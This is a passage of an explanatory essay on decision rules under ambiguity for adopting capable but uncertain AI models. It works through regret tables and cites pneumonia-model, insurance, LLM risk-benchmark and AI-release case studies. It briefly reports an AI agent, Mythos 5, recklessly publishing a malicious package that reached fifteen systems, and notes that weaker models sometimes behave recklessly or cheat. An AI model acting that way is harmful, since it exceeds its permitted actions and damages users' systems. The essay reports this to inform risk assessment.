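| Weaker model for everything | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Capable model for everything | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Capable model for 54.5% of the work | 27 | 27 | 27 |

If the organisation has to choose one model, minimax regret favours the capable one. Like maxmin over both hypotheses, it uses no weights, but it leads to the opposite choice because it counts a missed benefit as a loss. If the organisation can split the work between the models and gives the capable one a share *s*, its regret is 60(1 − *s*) under the benign hypothesis and 50*s* under the bad one. These are equal when *s* is 60/110, or about 54.5%.

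The remaining regret of 27 equals the most a perfect test can be worth to an organisation that averages, because at the break-even weight such an organisation loses about 27 on average from not knowing the answer, whatever it does.

Mogensen and Thorstad's objection to regret applies here too, because a new offer can change how the existing options compare. Suppose the organisation must pick one model, and a rival supplier offers another, built with a different safety method. The rival's model is worth 20 if the benign hypothesis is true and 60 if the bad one is. The largest regrets are now 80 for the capable model, 70 for the rival's and 60 for the weaker one. To minimise its largest regret, the organisation switches from the capable model to the weaker one, even though it doesn't take up the rival's offer.

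The smooth rule also leads to sharing. With a share *s*, the organisation gets 30 + 60*s* or 30 − 50*s*, and the exponential form with parameter *a* is highest when

0.8 × 60 × e^(−60*as*) = 0.2 × 50 × e^(50*as*), which gives *s* = ln(4.8)/(110*a*).

When this formula gives more than 1, the capable model gets all the work.

| Decision rule | Capable model's share | Value if benign | Value if bad | Average value |
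|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 90 | −20 | 68 |
| Smooth rule, *a* = 0.02 | 71% | 73 | −6 | 57 |
| Minimax regret | 54.5% | 63 | 3 | 51 |
| Smooth rule, *a* = 0.05 | 29% | 47 | 16 | 41 |
| Smooth rule, *a* = 0.1 | 14% | 39 | 23 | 35 |
| Maxmin over both hypotheses | 0% | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An organisation with an *a* of 0.05 would keep the weaker model if it had to choose only one. If it can split the work between them, it gives the capable model 29% and values the result at about 36 instead of 30. A perfect test is then worth about 23 to it instead of 29, because splitting the work has already recovered part of the value lost to caution.

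Under the smooth rule, refusing the capable model completely is never the best choice in this example, however large *a* is. When the model's share is very small, the two hypotheses give almost the same result, so its higher average outweighs the small penalty for ambiguity. Refusing to try the capable model on anything is therefore harder to defend than limiting it severely, although maxmin over both hypotheses does favour refusal, because even the smallest share makes the worst case slightly worse.

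In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009), the economist Charles Manski suggests that a public policy planner who doesn't know which treatment is better may want to give different treatments to people who look identical in the available data. Minimax regret leads to this kind of sharing in a large class of planning problems. Sharing resembles diversifying an investment portfolio, since the planner avoids making the same mistake with everyone.

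Some people will object that similar patients should get the same care. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, considers whether society might prefer equal treatment for its own sake. If a hospital assigns patients by lottery, they all have the same chance of each treatment, which may satisfy people who want equality before the draw. It won't satisfy people who think equality means getting the same care afterwards, but they have to accept that the hospital might then give everybody the worse treatment.

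Sharing also produces evidence, so the planner can change the shares as results come in. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, Manski applies minimax regret to each new group of patients, using the evidence available by then. The rule keeps splitting patients between treatments until the evidence shows which is better. Manski contrasts this with drug approval, in which regulators often rely on early substitutes for the outcomes that matter. An AI buyer who relies on a benchmark score does something similar.

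This differs from a standard trial because the share of work comes from the regret calculation, not from the sample size a statistician would want. In the worked example, suppose the organisation considers failure rates for the capable model from 1% to some limit *p*, where *p* is at least 7%. The capable model should then get 60/(1,000*p* − 10) of the work.

| Highest plausible failure rate | Capable model's share |
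|---|---|
| 20% | 32% |
| 12% | 54.5% |
| 9% | 75% |
| 7% | 100% |

By the rule of three, about 32 faithfully simulated years without a serious failure would lower the limit to 9%, and ten more would lower it to 7%. A few failures would raise the limit and reduce the share. The organisation would not need a new argument at every renewal. Developers' staged releases follow a similar idea.

The organisation could also spread its work across several capable models. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal on investments. When all the options are highly and about equally ambiguous, splitting money evenly comes close to giving the best worst case. Doing nothing counts as one option, and gets no more than an equal share if its results are as uncertain as the others'. The weaker model in the worked example is much better known, so the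 result gives no particular reason to split the work evenly there. It would be more relevant to a firm moving into work where no model has a record.

### When a small share is not safe

All these calculations assume that losses shrink in proportion to the share of work the capable model handles. If it handles half the invoices, it should cause about half as many serious failures, or failures half as large. This assumption is reasonable when each error affects only one invoice or one patient.

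Giving a model a smaller share of the work does not always reduce the damage it can do. An agent with access to a company's main database could leak all of it while handling only 5% of the tasks. In the 2026 incidents, a single malicious package that Mythos 5 published reached fifteen systems.

The results are very different if any use of the capable model exposes the organisation to the full yearly chance of a 1,000-unit loss, while the weaker model's expected loss still falls as its share falls.

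| Capable model's share | Value if benign | Value if bad | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 29% | 40 | −70 | 100 |
| 54.5% | 58 | −52 | 82 |
| 100% | 90 | −20 | 50 |

Sharing is now worse under minimax regret than using either model alone, because the organisation accepts all of the danger for only part of the benefit. The smooth organisation with an *a* of 0.05 should go back to using the weaker model for everything. A small trial would be as dangerous as full adoption, and could end the organisation before it learned anything.

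Before splitting work between the two models, an organisation should check what the capable model can access, as well as how many cases it handles. If a firm gives the model 5% of its invoices but also the password to the whole payment system, it has limited the benefit much more than the danger. Separate accounts, payment limits and isolated networks can make the possible loss roughly proportional to the model's share of the work.

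## How organisations have chosen

Organisations seldom say which decision rule they followed, and one may turn down a more capable model for any of several reasons. The test from the first section is whether an organisation that rejects the capable model would accept one with the same benefit and a documented failure rate of 3.2%. Real decisions almost never include such an offer, but laboratory experiments and surveys of insurers do.

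### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the networks ranked the one who died as the higher risk 86% of the time on one dataset (an AUC of 0.86). This compared with 77% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

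The project nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression. Another of its systems, which learned readable if-then rules, had produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a model that relied on this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have sent away some of the people who most needed that care.

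The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the data, but they had no way to look for other errors of the same kind. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. The logistic regression model contained the same error about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

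The stated reason for rejecting the networks was their opacity, which mattered because it left their rate of dangerous errors unknown. More testing on the same kind of data would not have helped much. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the project's other dataset, which covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. All of them had been treated in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient very unlikely to die there would also be very unlikely to die at home. This assumption fails for the asthma patients. A trial that sent patients home at random would have shown whether the assumption held, but it would have been unethical.

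The decision looks like maxmin, since possible errors that nobody had found or could rule out outweighed a measured gain in accuracy. A high estimate of the risk explains it about as well, because finding one dangerous rule is a good reason to expect more. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. Someone who believes this would also reject a network with a known rate of such errors, unless they could find and correct them. The researchers may therefore have cared more about being able to repair the model than about ambiguity.

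How much accuracy they gave up depends on the dataset. On the one that Cooper and colleagues used, eight methods had error rates within one percentage point of each other. Among the 30% of patients that each method ranked as lowest-risk, fewer than 1.5% died. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 450,000 cases, on average, to reliably distinguish logistic regression from another model. When the gain is that small, even a slight worry about hidden errors justifies choosing the readable model. The gap on the other dataset, 0.86 against 0.77, is harder to dismiss.

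Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tested a readable type of model called a GA2M. It draws one curve for each fact about the patient, showing how risk changes with that fact, and a heat map for each of a few important pairs. A doctor can inspect every curve and redraw any that look wrong. The table compares its AUC with that of other methods on Cooper's pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset on patients who returned to hospital within 30 days.

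| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model did at least as well as the opaque ones, apart from a negligible difference in the last column. The comparison leaves out neural networks, which in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, slightly more than the GA2M did. It also leaves out the dataset where the networks' lead was largest. So it does not prove that the project could have matched the networks' accuracy with a readable model.

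The GA2M also confirmed the researchers' suspicions. It had learned the asthma pattern, and it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, were treated earlier and more aggressively. Nobody in the original study had noticed the lung disease or chest pain pattern.

In the interview, Caruana said that readable models are now as accurate as opaque ones, and that some clinicians say they will never use any other kind. He helped to develop such models, and his argument concerns tabular data, such as ages and blood-test results. A hospital choosing a system to read scans or doctors' notes can't draw a curve for each pixel or word, so it may still have to choose between accuracy and readability.

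### Do people prefer accuracy or an explanation?

Organisations sometimes reject an opaque model because they expect customers or patients to object. Older surveys suggest the public is more flexible. Nussberger and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2022 that people valued interpretable AI across many uses, and valued it more when the stakes were high. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they prioritised accuracy, especially in high-stakes cases.

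Whether people prefer accuracy or explanations also depends on the setting. In 2021, van der Veer and colleagues reported on two British citizens' juries, in which ordinary people heard evidence and deliberated for several days. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in medical cases such as stroke diagnosis, but considered explanations at least as important as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. This may be because a patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant wants to know whether the decision was fair.

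These studies provide evidence about opacity but very little about ambiguity, because participants were told how accurate each system was. They chose between an opaque model with a known error rate and a readable one with a higher known error rate. A hospital that doesn't know how often its capable, opaque model fails can't assume from these results that patients would accept it.

### Experiments with unlikely losses

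The experiments described in the first section gave conflicting results on unlikely losses, the kind an AI buyer faces. The details of one experiment partly explain the conflict. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015), an earlier version of their 2018 article, reports an experiment in which 501 people each received €20 and chose between two bags of 100 coloured chips. In one version of the experiment, participants lost the €20 if a chip of the losing colour was drawn. The known bag held exactly ten losing chips. The other bag held up to ten colours in unknown proportions. Each person had picked their own losing colour before hearing the rules, so the experimenters could not have rigged the draw.

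In this version, 63% of people chose the unknown bag. Kocher and colleagues then varied the number of losing chips in the known bag to find the point at which each person switched. Two thirds switched so close to ten chips that they were probably neutral, so their original choice meant little. Among the rest, only 28% had chosen the unknown bag. A minority was therefore clearly averse to ambiguity, but the choices of the near-indifferent majority made the group as a whole appear to favour it.

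Another version is closer to an AI purchase, because it offered a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10. Again, about two thirds of people were close to neutral. Among the rest, the median person treated the unknown bag like a known bag with a 15% chance of loss.

If an organisation marked up the capable model's average failure rate in the same proportion, it would treat 3.2% as 4.8%. The model would then be worth 52 units a year, still well above the weaker model's 30. The organisation would prefer the weaker model only if it treated 3.2% as more than 7%. Attitudes to a €10 bet may not carry over to a hospital, but aversion of this strength is too mild to explain giving up more than half of the expected value.

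*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) supports the impression that ambiguity aversion is usually mild. It analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out on a different event. One event had a known chance of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. People could avoid the ambiguity entirely by holding equal amounts of the two uncertain assets.

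A Hurwicz-type rule fitted the choices of 42.9% of people better, while a single set of probabilities that treated all three events as equally likely was the better fit for 44.8%. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one half. In the worked example, the capable model ranks ahead if that weight is below about 0.545.

The even split between the two groups may matter more to an organisation than the average. Two purchasing managers with the same evidence could reach different decisions because one thinks in single probabilities and the other in ranges. Dembo and colleagues warn against using any one model to describe everyone.

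### How insurers price ambiguity

Insurers have to put a price on unknown odds, so their attitudes are easier to observe than a hospital board's. In *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked professional actuaries and other economically sophisticated people to price insurance, both as consumers and as firms. When a loss was unlikely, people in both roles gave prices that indicated aversion to ambiguity. The aversion weakened as the loss became more likely, and it was stronger in people acting as firms. This is some evidence that acting for an organisation makes people more cautious about unknown odds.

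In a later survey, reported in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), Hogarth and Kunreuther asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The actuaries suggested "considerably higher" prices when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when it was well specified. The survey also varied whether the losses were independent or all happened together, which helps to identify why the actuaries suggested higher prices.

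Suppose an insurer covers two machines. One expert puts each machine's chance of failing at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the insurer trusts both experts equally. The table compares these machines with two that have a documented failure rate of 20%.

| | No failure | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented rate, independent failures | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Disagreeing experts, independent failures | 65% | 30% | 5% |
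| Documented rate, machines fail together | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Disagreeing experts, machines fail together | 80% | 0% | 20% |

When failures are independent, the disagreement makes a double loss slightly more likely, as in Halevy and Feltkamp's two draws from an urn, so an insurer that merely dislikes risk should charge a little more. When the machines always fail together, the disagreement doesn't change the odds, and any insurer that follows expected utility should charge the same price with or without it. The actuaries' prices did not fit that prediction but were consistent with the procedures actuaries describe using, which raise the price for ambiguity whether or not the losses are linked.

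That result is hard to explain by risk aversion, but it need not reflect a personal dislike of unknown odds. Hogarth and Kunreuther point out that insurers compete. In the example, if a failure costs 1,000, an insurer that believes the optimistic expert would quote 100 and one that believes the pessimist would quote 300. Customers choose the lower price, and if the truth is in the middle, the insurer that wins their business loses an average of 100 per machine. Economists call this the winner's curse, and adding a surcharge when experts disagree is a sensible defence against it. Actuaries might add one out of habit when they answer a survey.

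Accountability is another motive. An actuary has to justify a price to the underwriters, who decide whether to accept the risk, and a cautious price may be easier to defend. Managers may also be paid a share of the profits but suffer badly if the firm becomes insolvent, so they have a reason to avoid large losses that shareholders might accept. The same pressures probably affect a hospital's technology committee.

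Interviews with actuaries showed that they started with formulas designed for known probabilities, then adjusted the results for ambiguity by judgement. One method in the actuarial literature multiplies the expected loss by one plus a "loading" for ambiguity, but the literature gave no guidance on the size of the loading. Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) likewise write that actuaries and underwriters rely on simple rules of thumb.

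In the worked example, full insurance against the capable model's failures would cost 32 units a year without any loading, and insurance for the weaker model would cost 10. A buyer who insured either model would prefer the weaker one only if the capable model's premium exceeded 70, a loading of about 119%, so a modest surcharge would not change the decision.

### Reserves and the risk of ruin

Other insurers start from the money they need to stay solvent. Hogarth and Kunreuther describe setting the premium so that the probability of exhausting the insurer's reserves stays below a limit. *Ambiguity and insurance: Robust capital requirements and premiums* develops this idea. Its insurer maximises profit but must also meet a survival requirement, which depends on the whole range of estimates of the probability of ruin and on the insurer's attitude to that range. This combines robust satisficing,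 which sets a requirement, with something like maxmin or the Hurwicz rule for judging whether the insurer meets it.

To see the effect on a buyer, suppose an insurer covers ten hospitals that all use the same AI model, and pays 1,000 units for each serious failure. It wants less than a 1% chance each year that payouts will exceed its reserves. Holding reserves costs it 10% of their value a year, and the premium covers that cost plus the expected payout. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the reserves exclude premiums and that failures are independent given the failure rate.

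| Model and method | Reserves for ten hospitals | Premium per hospital | Value left to each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Capable model, documented rate of 3.2% | 2,000 | 52 | 48 |
| Capable model, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 3,000 | 62 | 38 |
| Capable model, reserves sized for the bad hypothesis | 4,000 | 72 | 28 |

The rise from 2,000 to 3,000 happens because one hidden fault would affect all ten hospitals at once, and it does not require ambiguity aversion. The rise from 3,000 to 4,000 reflects ambiguity aversion, since the insurer sizes its reserves as though the bad hypothesis were true. The hospitals would still be better off with the capable model in this case. If reserves cost more than about 12.7% a year, however, the most cautious insurer's prices would make the weaker model the better choice. An insurer's ambiguity aversion could therefore lead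 a hospital to choose the weaker model even if the hospital itself is indifferent to ambiguity.

### Insurers and AI

Some insurers have gone further than raising prices. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities arising from AI. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

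An insurer following maxmin would exclude a risk when no acceptable premium would cover the worst plausible case. But insurers' main stated fear was that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. That would worry an insurer even if it knew the failure rate exactly, because insurance works by pooling losses that do not all happen together. Premiums for older liability policies also included nothing for AI risks that didn't exist when insurers set them. An insurer can exclude AI from a general policy simply to stop covering it for free, and then sell that cover separately.

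Insurers have withdrawn completely from markets before. Hogarth and Kunreuther attribute the failure of private insurance markets for floods, nuclear accidents and pollution partly to ambiguity. Governments came to share flood and nuclear risks with private insurers, while the private market for pollution cover collapsed. Unlike these risks, some kinds of AI failure are frequent and minor, so insurers can collect records of them quickly. Exclusions for those failures should become hard to justify within a few years, but exclusions for rare failures that affect every customer at once could last much longer.

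### Asking a language model for advice

A manager who asks an AI model to choose between two others may get an answer that reflects how that model treats ambiguity. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several small open models a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, an aversion to ambiguity that the paper describes as "far stronger than typical human levels". One version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order in which the options appeared.

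In the experiments with people described in the first section, an average of 56.6% were classed as averse to ambiguity. The models were therefore more uniform than people, but they wouldn't necessarily give up more to avoid ambiguity. The two urns were equally good on average, so the models gave up nothing by choosing the known one, and even the slightest preference would produce the same choice every time. Only red balls won, so the choices may instead reflect an expectation that the unknown urn held few red balls, a possibility that Ellsberg's paired bets rule out.

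Larger and newer models may behave differently. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested models' attitudes to known risks by having them choose between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which counts as neutral on the test's scale. Most of the 2026 models behaved like GPT-5.6 and treated each choice as a calculation. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

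Mikaelson and colleagues did not test unknown odds, so their results do not show that the newest models are neutral towards ambiguity. They do suggest that small models are a poor guide to the ones an organisation would actually consult. They also show that the cautious models are sensitive to presentation. Opus 5's valuation of the same gamble moved by up to 1.5 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented the questions together or one at a time.

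An organisation could reduce its exposure to these attitudes by asking the model for each option's value under each hypothesis and the failure rate at which the choice would change, then applying its own decision rule. If it does ask for a recommendation, it should ask several times and reverse the order of the options.

### Anthropic's release decisions

Developers make a related choice when they decide how to release a new model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had needed. The safeguards were meant to stop people from using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the need for them in its previous models. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it adopted them without having determined that the model was capable enough to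 require them.

Putting the burden of proof on safety in this way resembles maxmin, because the decision depends on the highest plausible danger rather than the average estimate. Hill's version, which requires more confidence when the stakes are higher, fits even better. Under it, a developer that accepts ordinary evidence about billing errors can reasonably demand much stronger evidence about biological weapons.

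Whether the decision shows ambiguity aversion depends on how much the safeguards cost. Suppose safeguards for the capable model in the worked example would halve the loss from each failure.

| How the developer releases the capable model | Value if benign | Value if bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 90 | −20 | 68 |
| With safeguards that cost 5 units a year | 90 | 35 | 79 |
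| With safeguards that cost 20 units a year | 75 | 20 | 64 |

Under every rule discussed so far, a developer would prefer the light safeguards to none, because they help if the bad hypothesis is true and do no net harm if the benign one is. The rules differ on the more burdensome safeguards. A developer that averages would adopt these only if it gave the bad hypothesis a weight above about 0.27, while one using maxmin would adopt them unless it could rule that hypothesis out. Anthropic expected its new measures to make Claude refuse requests only on a very narrow set of topics, which suggests that users would lose little. Its decision is therefore consistent with ambiguity aversion, but a developer that averaged could easily have made the same one.

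In April 2026, Anthropic went further and restricted access to a whole model. Because of a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to hack into systems, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software. The main reason seems to have been a high estimate of the danger. A developer that has watched a model break into software knows that attackers could use it to do the same, so it has reason to keep the model from them even if it is not averse to ambiguity. It was still uncertain how much damage attackers would do before anyone repaired the flaws, but planning for a bad case is prudent when an opponent can choose the targets.

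The restriction also resembles minimax regret, since it avoids the worst outcome of either extreme. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, software companies would have lost a chance to find flaws before attackers did. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers could have started looking for them at the same time as defenders. But Anthropic chose the users with the most to protect, whereas a planner splitting cases between two treatments would have chosen at random. Anthropic's selection could raise the benefit and lower the danger together, which someone who averages over the possible outcomes would also want.

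### Sending some requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Users get the capable model for most purposes, and the safeguards choose between the two models for each request. This is like applying maxmin separately to each kind of task.

Suppose a filter diverts requests that account for 5% of each model's benefit but 80% of its chance of serious failure. Under the bad hypothesis, the capable model then brings in 95 units and has an expected loss of 24, while the weaker model adds 2 units and has an expected loss of 8.

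| Arrangement | Value if benign | Value if bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model for everything | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Capable model for everything | 90 | −20 | 68 |
| Filter catches 80% of the danger | 87 | 65 | 83 |
| Filter catches 40% of the danger | 87 | 21 | 74 |

With the better filter, the combination beats the weaker model under both hypotheses, so a user can choose it without deciding how to treat ambiguity. It also gives up only 3 units if the capable model turns out to be safe. With the worse filter, an organisation that averages over the hypotheses would still choose the combination, but one that uses maxmin would again choose the weaker model. The maxmin choice switches to the combination when the filter catches about 48% of the danger.

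Part of the ambiguity about the model has therefore become ambiguity about the filter. A filter is easier to test than a model's general behaviour, because testers can feed it thousands of dangerous requests and count how many get through. That count may go out of date quickly, since attackers will look for wording that the filter misses. A filter for dangerous requests also doesn't stop a model from behaving recklessly during an ordinary task, as Mythos 5 did when it published a malicious package.

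Under this design, a security company that pays for Fable 5 may find that the weaker model answers many of its legitimate questions, because they look like an attacker's requests. A published score for the capable model alone could therefore be misleading, so the company should test the whole system on its own work.

### Safety margins in the EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, those that could pose what the law calls systemic risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. Developers who sign must decide in advance what level of each risk they would accept, and leave a safety margin when they judge whether a model meets that standard.

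The margin has to account for several kinds of uncertainty. A model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when someone gives it better tools. Tests may miss some of what the model can do, and people may get around the safeguards. The developer should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

This is close to robust satisficing, with the accepted level of risk as the requirement. The rule is averse to ambiguity because the margin depends on the quality of the evidence. If every model needed the same margin, a well-documented model and a poorly understood one with the same average failure rate would face the same test.

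Suppose that the regulator in the worked example accepts a failure rate of up to 7% a year and requires a margin of two error units. The capable model has an average rate of 3.2% and, as before, an error unit of 3 percentage points, so the regulator would treat its rate as 9.2% and reject it. A model with a documented rate of 3.2% and an error unit of 0.2 points would count as 3.6% and pass. With a required margin of one unit, the capable model would count as 6.2% and also pass. The code leaves the size of the margin largely to the developer, who has to justify it, so two developers could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

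The code also has a lighter procedure for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The developer compares the new model, one risk at a time, with a reference model that it knows well and has no reason to consider unsafe. The new model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the two is likely to increase the risk. The developer can then skip the independent external evaluation that the code would otherwise require for that risk.

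This provision works like the rule of keeping to a default that Gilboa and colleagues describe, and it saves effort where another full assessment would probably reveal little. For dangerous abilities such as designing a pathogen, a lower score is a sensible sign of lower risk. It would be a much worse guide to recklessness or cheating, where weaker models have sometimes behaved worse than stronger ones. The provision therefore depends heavily on how seriously developers look for other differences.

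The lighter procedure also gives developers a reason to offer weaker models that is unrelated to their attitude to ambiguity. If a full assessment of the capable model would cost a developer 50 units and the lighter assessment of the weaker model 5, offering the weaker model saves 45 units, even if the developer is certain that both are safe. An outsider who saw only the final choice could easily attribute it to caution instead.
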